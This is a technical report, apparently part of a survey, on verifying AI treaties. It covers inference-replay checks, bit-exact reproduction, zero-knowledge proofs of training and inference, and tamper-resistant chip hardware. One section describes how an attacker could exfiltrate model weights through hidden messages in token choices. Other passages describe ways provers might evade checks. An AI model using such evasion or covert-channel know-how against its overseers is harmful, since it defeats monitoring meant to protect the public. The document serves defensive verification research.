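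More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly between honest runs. With false alarms limited to 1%, Token-DiFR distinguished the 4-bit version from the honest ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens, which is a few paragraphs of text. The less precise memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, when the honest runs came from different types of chip, the method did not reliably detect the slightly more random choices or a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, the method detected both within a few thousand tokens.

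Such error rates are good enough for checking a commercial service, but a false alarm under a treaty could become a diplomatic incident. The verifier would have to test larger batches of text or re-check every failure before accusing anyone.

A pass supports the claim that this approved model produced these outputs with these settings and this seed. Simpler tests check only whether a text is plausible for the model, and a provider could get around one of them by adjusting a single setting. That trick did not work against Token-DiFR. Token-DiFR doesn't show how the company trained the model, or whether other models were running on other chips. It also hasn't been tried on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one.

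The other version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the calculations inside the model. It can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but a pass proves less, because it shows only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. A dishonest provider could produce the text some other way and then run it through the approved model to create a matching record.

Both versions of the check require a copy of the model's weights. This is not an obstacle for open models, and their customers already have a reason to run such checks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K2 model, compared other companies' versions of it with a reference, and some reached only 61–72% similarity on a rough measure. For a secret model, the weights would have to stay in a checking room.

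### Secrets hidden in ordinary answers

Any mismatch that the verifier tolerates leaves room for hidden messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much. In its scenario, an attacker controls the computers that run a model and smuggles out its weights, a little at a time, inside answers to an accomplice posing as a customer.

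An attacker who could choose freely among 100,000 tokens at each position could hide about 17 bits of the stolen file in every token. That falls to one bit if the verifier would accept only two tokens, and to zero if it would accept only one. The researchers prove that an attacker who wants to avoid detection can't send more information than the range of acceptable answers allows. So they recompute a random sample of answers from the recorded seeds, estimate how likely rounding was to produce each token, and flag the unlikely ones.

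For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5% of the outgoing text's capacity for hidden information and slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200. If the model is about as large as one day's traffic, stealing it would take more than 200 days instead of one. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) tested the defence against a more active attacker on six models and found that the slowdown fell to a factor of between 60 and 118.

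Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as below 10^-2 in their summary but as 10^-2 percent, a hundred times lower, in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest answer of 600 tokens would set off about six false alarms at the higher rate, while only about one such answer in 17 would set off any at the lower rate.

This kind of limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. Half a percent of a terabyte of daily traffic is five gigabytes. Stealing a huge model at that rate would be slow, but a document or the results of a secret experiment would easily fit. Either leak could matter under a treaty. For example, a prover whose cables are monitored might use the same channel to send out the results of undeclared work.

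The proof also assumes that the attacker has no side channels, such as the timing of messages, and that the log of inputs and outputs is complete. It further assumes that nobody can predict which answers the verifier will check, and that the computer checking them can be trusted. A company protecting itself from a thief can try to arrange all this on its own premises. Two rival states would have to build the log and the checking computer together, because neither would trust the other's.

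### Matching every bit

If re-running a computation reproduced its result exactly, the verifier wouldn't have to allow for any differences between the two results. Researchers disagree about whether this is practical. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing AI services, treats exact reproduction as infeasible and instead checks that a calculation stayed within an allowed distance of a reference model. In *EigenAI* (2026), a company describes its own service as exactly reproducible on fixed types of chip, using specially written software. Others can re-run the computation behind an answer during a challenge period, and the operator loses a deposit if the results differ.

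Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that reproducing results exactly often requires no special software. He rented Nvidia chips and ran various open models on two widely used, unmodified programs, without turning on any settings for reproducibility. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the chip type, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. Two chips of the same type in different companies' data centres also gave identical results.

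The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to whole numbers, for which some software added up partial results in whatever order they happened to arrive. Everywhere else, the apparent randomness came from conditions that the prover could have written down. Cankaya lists what it would need to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the model was divided among the chips
- the software versions
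- the number of requests that the chips processed together at each step

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per step. The verifier also needs the settings and seed for any random choices. The prover doesn't have to store all the intermediate numbers. It can store a hash of one result from late in the calculation, because that result depends on everything before it. The verifier can then recompute the result and compare hashes, but this works only if the recomputed result is exactly the same.

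Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips. He tested it on the two kinds of building block that are repeated in the layers of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. For one kind, the program matched every intermediate number on four types of Nvidia chip. For the other, more complex kind, it matched all 71 million numbers compared for a 4,000-token text. A verifier could therefore check a calculation without owning the same chips as the prover, and could choose hardware it has more reason to trust.

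Imitating a chip is slow, but the verifier only needs to check a sample. Cankaya estimates the computation needed to check 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The raw arithmetic would take about three server processors a day. He expects imitating the chip to multiply the work at least tenfold, which raises the number to about 30 processors. By the same reasoning, checking ten times as many texts of 100,000 tokens each would take nearly 3,000 processors.

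Exact matching also lets the verifier detect an undeclared change of software or chip, because the change affects rounding and so alters the last digits. If the prover secretly adds its own requests to a declared group, the larger group often changes the rounding too, but not always. In Cankaya's tests, group size stopped affecting how the models read a prompt once the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the content of the other requests never had any effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek has software that gives the same results for any group size, so extra requests run with it would leave no trace in the output. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software in which group size does affect the result.

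An exact match supports the claim that this model produced these outputs on this type of chip with this software, and it rules out information hidden in rounding errors. Like the other methods, it provides no evidence about calculations that the prover never declared.

It is also limited to inference so far. Cankaya's imitation program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, although most leading models are of this type. When he ran such models on real chips, all but one gave identical results each time, but he tested only Nvidia hardware. Training is harder to reproduce because its software more often adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Versions with a fixed order exist, and according to Cankaya, developers of leading models already prefer them because they make training more stable. If these versions make whole training segments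 exactly repeatable, a cluster like Shavit's could compare hashes of the weights without needing a tolerance for differences.

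## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

Re-running part of a calculation requires the company to load its secret weights into a computer that both sides trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company does everything on its own machines and sends the verifier a file, often small enough to email, that proves the calculation was correct. The verifier can usually check the file within seconds, but producing it takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

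### From a layer to a list of equations

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds. For example, a tiny layer with inputs 2 and 4 and secret weights 3 and 5 outputs 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. If the company has already published a commitment to the weights, it can claim to know two numbers that match the commitment and satisfy the equation 2 × first + 4 × second = 26. Because this is an exact statement, the company can prove it without revealing the weights. A real model produces billions of these equations, linked because each layer's output is the next layer's input.

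Some steps don't fit this form, such as the exponentials a language model uses to turn its scores into probabilities. For these, the two sides agree on a public table of permitted input-output pairs, and the company proves that every pair it used is in the table.

The verifier doesn't have to go through the equations one by one. Suppose the company multiplies two grids of numbers (matrices), A and B, and claims that the result is C. If each grid has 10,000 rows and columns, redoing the work takes 10^12 multiplications. But the verifier can choose a random list of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only about 3 × 10^8. A small case looks like this:

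- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the company claims that C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
- The verifier picks r = (1, 10). Then B × r = (65, 87), and A × (65, 87) = (239, 543).
- C × r is also (239, 543), so the claim passes. With 51 in place of 50, C × r would have been (239, 553).

To get a false C past this test, the company would have to know r beforehand or be very lucky.

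In this version the verifier still sees all three grids. A zero-knowledge proof keeps them behind commitments and uses a related method called sumcheck, described in the review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Over n rounds, each with a fresh random number, sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to a claim about one value. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The company then settles the last claim by opening its commitment at a single point. The proof starts from the model's output and works back, turning each claim about a layer's output into one claim about its input and another about its weights.

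In many systems the company gets the random numbers by hashing its own messages, so it can't choose them to suit itself. Anyone can then check the finished proof without talking to the company.

### What the proof hides

The verifier learns that the committed model gave this output for this input. It learns nothing about the weights or the numbers passed between layers, provided that the commitments don't let it confirm guesses about them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a row of weights has a small enough range of likely values for a verifier to confirm a guess. Their system for auditing finished models, *zkLLMPoT*, therefore mixes a random number into each row, as a state would when committing to its number of chips.

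The architecture is harder to hide. The verifier needs to know which equations to check, and these follow from the number of layers, their width and the kind of attention (the part of the model that relates words to one another). Baker and colleagues note that ZKML, zkLLM and a related audit system all fail to keep the architecture private, although developers often treat it as highly sensitive. Liang and colleagues also treat the architecture as public. This does no harm for an open model, but a company with a secret model would reveal part of what it wanted to protect.

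### Arithmetic without rounding

The test with the random list works only if both routes give exactly the same answer. On an AI chip they often wouldn't, because the chip rounds after each step, so an honest company would often fail. Proof systems therefore calculate in a finite field, where whole numbers wrap around at a chosen prime, like hours on a clock. With the prime 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. Nothing is rounded, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the answer.

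To use such a system, the company first has to convert its model to whole numbers. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.7318 becomes 731, and the last digit is dropped. The proof then covers the converted copy, not the calculation the chips did. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, the copy may produce a different one, so a valid proof might not match an accurate log. A company could avoid this by serving the converted model to its customers.

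The mismatch is more serious in training because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Small differences build up, and the copy would soon stop matching any hashes the company had recorded from its chips.

Field arithmetic is also slow. Many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips get their speed from multiplying 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Xia and colleagues note that, until very recently, proof software did not use the chips' fastest circuits. The proof must also cover every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a model with seven billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It fits on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory only by handling one layer at a time.

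### What proofs have cost so far

The overheads below allow only a rough comparison because developers reported them for different hardware and levels of security. The figures come from Xia and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), which also proposes a new design.

| System | What it proved | Time to produce the proof |
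|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | One output of a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip |
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step of an image model with 10 million weights | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step of models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds on one A100 |
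| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | The main operations in one pass over 512 tokens, for 13 billion weights | 131 seconds on one A100, added up from separate tests |

Proof size is no longer much of a problem. A zkLLM proof is under 200 kilobytes, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, a system whose proofs have a constant size.

Speed remains a problem, and reported results don't always carry over to larger models. DeepProve, which covers whole generated texts, reaches 174 tokens a minute with a version of GPT-2. When Xia and colleagues tried it on a model with seven billion weights, it failed in every configuration. The company Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100. That would be about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, on a model more than twice the size, but the claim comes from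 the company's blog and hasn't been peer reviewed.

VeriLoRA was an important advance because it covers changes to a model as well as its use. It proves LoRA fine-tuning, in which the large original model stays fixed and a small add-on is trained. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. In Xia and colleagues' largest test, with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, the proof took 327 seconds and needed 45 gigabytes of memory, more than the smaller type of A100 has. Checking a proof took 14–31% as long as generating it.

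Ordinary training changes all the weights. Of the proofs in the table that cover this kind of training, Kaizen's covers the largest model, but that model is more than a thousand times smaller than the one zkLLM handled.

#### What the 131 seconds cover

zkLLMPoT, short for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models", proves how well a finished model performs, not that any training took place. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the model's average prediction error, and the company commits to its weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. The company then runs the committed model on the texts and proves its score. The proof covers only this evaluation, so it takes the same amount of computation regardless of the number of training steps.

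Liang and colleagues give a proving time of 131 seconds for one forward pass over 512 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. They calculated this by adding separate benchmark times for the main operations, measuring the matrix multiplications directly and estimating the other operations partly from curves fitted to smaller tests. The inputs were artificial data with the right dimensions. They report no complete proof for a model of this size.

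The 131 seconds also exclude the time needed to commit to the weights, which is 124–142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for 13 billion. The company only has to do this once per model. The proof doesn't cover the backward pass or the weight updates.

zkLLM needed 803 seconds for four times as many tokens, so the improvement per token is from about 0.39 to 0.26 seconds, and even that flatters the newer system. Attention compares every token with the earlier ones, so its cost grows faster than the length of the text.

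The privacy guarantee assumes that the auditor follows the procedure, even if they try to learn more from the results. A rival state acting as auditor might not follow it.

### Proving 3,000 answers instead of all of them

Suppose a treaty allows a company to run only one approved model, with 13 billion weights, and the company has committed to a log of its answers. The verifier draws 3,000 entries of 2,048 tokens each and asks for a zkLLM proof of each. At 803 seconds per proof, this would take about 670 hours on one A100, or a day on 28 of them. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use, the proofs would cost about $1,340.

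Checking about 3,000 randomly chosen entries gives a 95% chance of catching the company if one entry in a thousand is false. If the company handled a trillion tokens a day (a round number for illustration), generating proofs for all of them would take about 4.5 million A100s running continuously.

Nobody has published zkLLM proofs for much larger models. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, 3,000 proofs for a model ten times as large would take 6,700 A100-hours, which a big AI company could easily supply.

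Sampling weakens the guarantee, though. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) points out that the proofs cover only the answers the verifier samples. For the rest, the verifier knows only that the company can no longer alter its record. The company would also have to generate its answers with the whole-number version of the model, or near-ties would cause false alarms.

By Cankaya's estimates, re-running the answers would be much cheaper than using zero-knowledge proofs, but it would require a checking room for the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs make sense where paying for the extra chips is more acceptable than putting the weights in such a room.

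The same approach doesn't work for training. The 300 segments in the earlier example amounted to 0.3% of the run. If a proof takes a thousand times as much computing as the work it covers, as in VeriLoRA, proving those segments would take three times as much as the entire run. The samples therefore have to be much smaller than a segment.

### A design that samples single operations

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab and Sorbonne University published such a design in June 2026. The paper includes some supporting measurements but not a working system. The design relies on Merkle trees, which let a company commit to billions of numbers with one hash and later reveal any of them separately.

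Suppose the company has a list of eight numbers. It hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs to make four, then two, then one. It publishes only the last hash, the root. To show that the fifth number is 42, it reveals 42 and three hashes: that of the sixth number, the one that covers the seventh and eighth, and the one that covers the first four. The verifier hashes 42, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. Doubling the list adds only one hash to those the company reveals, so a list of a billion numbers needs about 30. In the blueprint, the company does this calculation inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier doesn't see the 42 either.

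Before training, the company writes a specification of one training step, including the layers, the number format, the order of additions and the random seeds. It publishes a commitment that combines a hash of the specification with the Merkle roots of the data set and the starting weights. The verifier then picks random examples from the data, and the company runs one complete training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. Without this proof, nothing would connect the specification to what runs on real chips.

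During training, the company builds Merkle trees for six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. For Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers' example, that makes 756 trees per step. The company links the roots from successive steps in a hash chain. It also keeps the weights from the last 100 steps, at about 810 gigabytes per step, so that it can repeat an earlier step.

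A network tap outside the company's control hashes the traffic between servers. All the other records come from the company, which could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened, so the verifier compares them with the tap's hashes. The verifier owns the tap in the stronger version of this scheme. The weaker version uses a network card with signed software instead, which is easier to install but also easier for a state to subvert.

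When the verifier issues a challenge, it reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. By this point the company can no longer change its records. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the company has to prove. The company loads the old weights, repeats the step and passes the relevant numbers to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program on secret inputs and proves that it ran correctly.

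The program checks that the numbers belong to the committed trees and that redoing the sampled operation gives the committed result. If the result crossed a cable, it must also appear at the right place in the hashed traffic. The verifier receives a pass and a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

#### Proving the chip's own rounding

This system is meant to prove the calculation that the chip did, including rounding, whereas earlier systems changed the model to fit the proof. The program splits each 16-bit number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, so the rounding rules can be written as equations in a finite field. The researchers estimate that each multiplication and addition needs about 90 equations.

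The quick test with a random list doesn't work on rounded numbers, and checking every entry is impractical because a single large matrix multiplication in Llama would take about 5 × 10^13 equations. Instead, the verifier checks a random sample of 4,605 of the 33.5 million entries in the result. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the chance that the sample misses them all is at most about 10^−20. If only one in 10,000 is false, that chance rises to 63%.

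#### Hiding the architecture

In this design, one program checks every model and reads each model's specification as a secret input. The verifier can inspect the program but sees only the hash of the specification. This solves a problem the earlier systems left open, but some information still leaks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could work out the number of layers and the approximate size of the model. The number of training steps and the training schedule are also public.

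To enforce a limit on FLOP, each proof would add the FLOP of its step to a running total and show that the total was still below the limit. In the blueprint this total is public, so the verifier would learn how much compute the run had used, not just that it was below the limit.

Both sides also have to trust the tap. The company must be sure that the tap never passes on the unprotected traffic it handles between servers, and the verifier must be sure that the company hasn't tampered with the tap. The security analysis doesn't cover a compromised tap, collusion between the tap and the company, or side channels.

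### An overhead of 10%, or of 500,000 times

The researchers expect all this to add about 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, an estimate based only partly on measurements.

| Source of the cost | Share of the training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips' results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a Llama model with seven billion weights and eight H100 chips |
| Building the Merkle trees | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate; a trial version took 1.6–3.3% |
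| Storing old weights | Less than 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proving about 10,600 challenges | 0.33% | Estimate, with an assumed proving speed |

Baker and colleagues estimate the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times. They compared the 803 seconds zkLLM takes to produce a proof with a benchmark in which the same type of chip, running the same model without proofs, generated 668 tokens a second, or about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds. They counted each proof as covering one token, which makes sense if every new token needs its own proof. But zkLLM's proof covers a pass over 2,048 tokens, and a model can process a finished text in a single pass. Spread over those tokens, the overhead is about 260 times.

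Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the 500,000-fold figure as an overhead for training and describe their own overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude lower. But Baker and colleagues calculated the 500,000-fold figure for inference, and the two figures measure different things. Baker and colleagues' figure compares the work of proving a calculation with the work of doing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figure is mostly the overhead of keeping good records, plus proofs for a tiny part of the run.

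Proofs would remain expensive by the blueprint's own estimates. Proving every operation in one training step of Llama would take about 5.5 × 10^18 equations, or about 174 years at the assumed speed of a billion equations a second on 1,024 chips. Sampling entries within the step reduces this to about seven hours and $14,000. Doing the same for all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. Nearly all the savings therefore come from leaving most of the run unproved.

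The security that the 0.33% provides depends on how the company cheats. Of the 10,600 challenges, 10,000 check a single operation each. If the company falsified everything in 1% of the steps, these challenges would almost certainly detect it. If it falsified only one of the 126 layers in each of those steps, they would detect it about 55% of the time. A single false step in a run of 100,000 steps would probably go undetected.

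A FLOP limit is easier to check, because breaking it takes large changes. A wider model would have weights that don't fit the committed tree. Extra steps would show up as extra traffic at the tap. If a company secretly trained on α times as much data as it declared, the chance that Q random checks of the training examples would expose it is

P = 1 − α^(−Q)

If a company trains on twice the data it declared, half the training steps use undeclared examples, and seven checks catch it 99% of the time. If it uses only 10% more data than it declared, the verifier needs 49 checks for the same detection rate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that enforcing a FLOP limit this way would cost $15,000–25,000 per run. The checks would not detect a separate run on chips without a tap.

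### What nobody has built yet

The blueprint covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or a run spread over several data centres. The researchers think it can be extended to cover these without starting again. They list 13 open problems, three of which matter most for the schedule.

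The riskiest part is backpropagation, which calculates how to change each of the model's weights during training. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model using the same arithmetic that the chips use. The researchers' first target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if this attempt fails for a fundamental reason.

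The second is to make attention repeatable without slowing it down too much. Measured on its own, the backward pass through attention takes 23–82% longer in repeatable mode, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Large runs also split single layers between the chips in a server. In the researchers' tests, sending traffic between those chips in a fixed order reduced its bandwidth by at least 64%. They hope to avoid this loss with custom software, but the 2–10% estimate doesn't include it.

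The third is to match the bytes on the cable with the numbers in the trees. The software that moves data between Nvidia chips has no fixed public format, and it often sends partial sums. The tap also can't capture data that stays inside a server.

Even a finished system would have to handle hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a training run the size of Llama's, and each one looks just like a deliberate change.

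One estimate is that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, in mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. The estimate depends on several research fields making progress at the same time, and it looks optimistic while the proof of backpropagation is still missing. Checking training runs under a treaty before then would require re-execution or reports from the chips.

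## AI chips that report on their own use

Leading AI chips already have some of the security features such reports would need. Chip designers added them mostly for cloud customers, who don't want the computer's owner to read their data.

One of these features is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, such as its firmware. The manufacturer signs each approved version with a secret number called a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key that anyone may know. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about which software it is running. Confidential computing combines secure boot and attestation with a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that should prevent even the computer's owner from reading or changing what is inside. According to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or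 announced versions of confidential computing.

Confidential computing also lets two parties combine secret data for a single purpose, such as testing one party's secret model with the other's secret questions. Each side encrypts its data so that only a program both have approved, running on a specific machine, can decrypt it.

### One signed report, from chip to verifier

Some companies, including EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, use these features to record how a model was trained. The process works roughly as follows, as Petrie and Aarne describe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025):

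1. The chip leaves the factory with a private key in protected memory, and the manufacturer adds the matching public key to a list.
2. When the chip starts, secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.
3. The chip's key and a similar key in the server's main processor sign a record of the software loaded at the start. They also sign a temporary key for the session.
4. The temporary key signs any code and data that the company loads later, such as the training program and the training texts.
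5. The company gives the verifier the signed record and detailed logs. The verifier looks up the chip's public key, checks the signatures and confirms that the logs match.

In this version, the verifier sees the code and the data. To keep them secret, a program that both sides have approved would have to check the logs on the company's computers and sign only the result.

A valid report shows that a chip with a listed key loaded particular software and data. It doesn't show what the same chip did in other sessions, because the company can run software that keeps no records. Baker and colleagues outline a way to prevent this with a secure boot that the owner can't turn off, so that every session leaves a certificate. They also note that a model's weights would be hard to identify if the company disguised them.

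A chip's report is also only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer. A manufacturer that kept a copy of the chip's key could sign reports of work that the chip never did, or it could approve firmware that produces false reports. Under a treaty between the United States and China, China would have to rely on Nvidia's keys and the United States on Huawei's. Baker and colleagues think the power to approve software could pass from the manufacturer to the verifier, but the manufacturer would still have designed the circuits that hold the keys.

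The prover has the chips in its own building, and researchers with physical access have defeated commercial enclaves. In April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips or the next generation will be secure enough, partly because security features can slow a chip down or delay its release. Petrie and Aarne think chips' reports on their own use might be good enough for regulation within one country, where a large effort to defeat them would be hard to hide. Between rival states, they see the reports as a stopgap, to be combined with seals, other sensors and intelligence work.

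### A second processor in a sealed box

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, argues that software checks are easy to undermine unless the hardware protects them. The most detailed proposal for such hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), is an overview, and the second is Petrie and Aarne's study of the technical options.

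A flexHEG puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the chip and signs reports about it. This processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so it is easier to inspect. Its designers can also publish its whole design without revealing how the AI chip works.

In the strongest version, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor to enter the chip. The company declares each operation, and the guarantee processor repeats a random part of it to check that the result matches. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to keep up with one of the chip's 192 main computing units.

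In existing servers, the proposal's preferred place for the guarantee processor is the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and can read the AI chip's memory. Other manufacturers can also supply a replacement card. However, the data it reads from memory passes through other components first, so a sophisticated cheater might be able to falsify it.

The enclosure could be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see whether anyone has opened it. A stronger, tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts through it, and a battery that keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its keys and can no longer sign reports. It could also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

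Sealing an AI chip is harder than sealing the small security devices that banks and governments use, because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. The air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the enclosure wall without giving an attacker a way in. If an enclosure holds many chips, one will eventually fail, and nobody can open the enclosure to replace it, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares. They found four security devices on sale that have the top rating under the American FIPS 140 standard and no publicly known break-ins, but they still think a state could probably get into the best enclosures available today.

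#### Controlling which chips can work together

A chip in a huge training run may look, on its own, as if it is doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the guarantee processors also control the links between chips. Before a job starts, the company declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a key, encrypts the data its chip sends out, and gives the key only to the declared recipients, so no other chip can read the data.

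The verifier could use this to limit how many chips work together, or to check which ones worked together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its slower connection to the rest of the network would take about 0.5%.

### Counting the FLOP behind a model

Suppose a treaty limits training to 10^26 FLOP per model. Each guarantee processor can count the operations on its own chip, but training a model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the processors passed on only running totals, they would count some work several times. Petrie and Aarne propose that each processor keep a log with a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data. It sends the log with the data, and the recipient compares it with its own log and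 keeps the higher count for each chip.

| What happens | Entry for chip A | Entry for chip B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 FLOP and sends the result back to A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A does 500 more and sends the result to B | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |

With a single running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 in the second row and arrived at 5,000.

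The log stays small, at about 30 megabytes for a million chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a full record of every operation would grow by a gigabyte every second for 100,000 chips.

A cheater could try to reset the count by training a model up to the limit, taking it out, and bringing it back in disguised as training data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor hashes all incoming data, and an auditor has to confirm that they have inspected the data with that hash, perhaps by sampling it. Alternatively, the processor could admit only data whose hash was recorded some months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP in steps of 10^26 would take at least 30 months.

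After training, the full log shows how many chips took part and how much each one did. The verifier doesn't need to see this log, because the guarantee processors can add up the entries and sign a certificate that training took less than 10^26 FLOP, without giving the exact total. This reveals less than the zero-knowledge blueprint, which makes the running total public. But some information still gets out. An auditor may have to look at training data, and Petrie and colleagues expect early devices to need physical inspections, which require a register of the devices' owners and locations.

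The certificate covers only one model, so the verifier also needs certificates for all the other work done on the company's chips. Together, the certificates have to add up to everything the chips could have done in that time. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could stop any job that reaches the limit. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the count may miss work whose results are never passed on, such as failed attempts at generating training data.

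All this is a sketch. A FLOP limit is also one of the easier rules to check, since many others can't be reduced to a calculation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for security flaws in software. The device can't detect whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Trusting a chip that a rival made

A state would have to trust reports from devices that its rival may have designed, manufactured and installed. The third part of the flexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), addresses this problem. Publishing the design helps, but experts can miss a subtle, deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

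They would prefer the two sides to design at least the enclosure together, with each side justifying every choice to the other. Physical security is a less established science than cryptography, so it is harder to check an enclosure that someone else designed. Existing designs may be good enough for the software and the logic of the guarantee processor.

If the two sides can't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side could then falsify a report alone, but either could make the device lock by rigging its own processor. The processors would also need an enclosure that both sides trust, perhaps two nested boxes, one made by each side. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could raise the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

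They also consider having each side make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each has good reason to make those enclosures hard to open. They reject this for guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let the manufacturer restrict the other side's chips.

#### Watching the factory and examining the chips

Someone could tamper with even a soundly designed chip during manufacturing. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose cameras in the factories and inspectors from each bloc. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and finished devices would go to customers at random so that a cheater couldn't arrange to buy a rigged batch.

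Inspectors would also pick about one device in 1,000 for much more thorough tests, including detailed imaging of some of the chips. If ten devices were rigged, they would have a 1% chance of picking at least one. The chance would rise to 63% with 1,000 rigged devices, and with 10,000 they would almost certainly pick one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a government hiding a large training run, which would require thousands of rigged devices. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model, so sampling is a poor defence against theft.

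These figures also assume that inspectors would recognise a rigged chip. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem because no one has yet developed a reliable way to compare a scan of a chip with its design files. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine designs and randomly chosen chips under strict secrecy. Manufacturers would have to accept that these experts would learn some of their trade secrets.

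#### Chips that already exist

None of this covers the millions of AI chips already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion. New network cards and enclosures could make some older chips verifiable. Aarne and Petrie want the rest to be registered, so that nobody can secretly gather them in an undeclared data centre.

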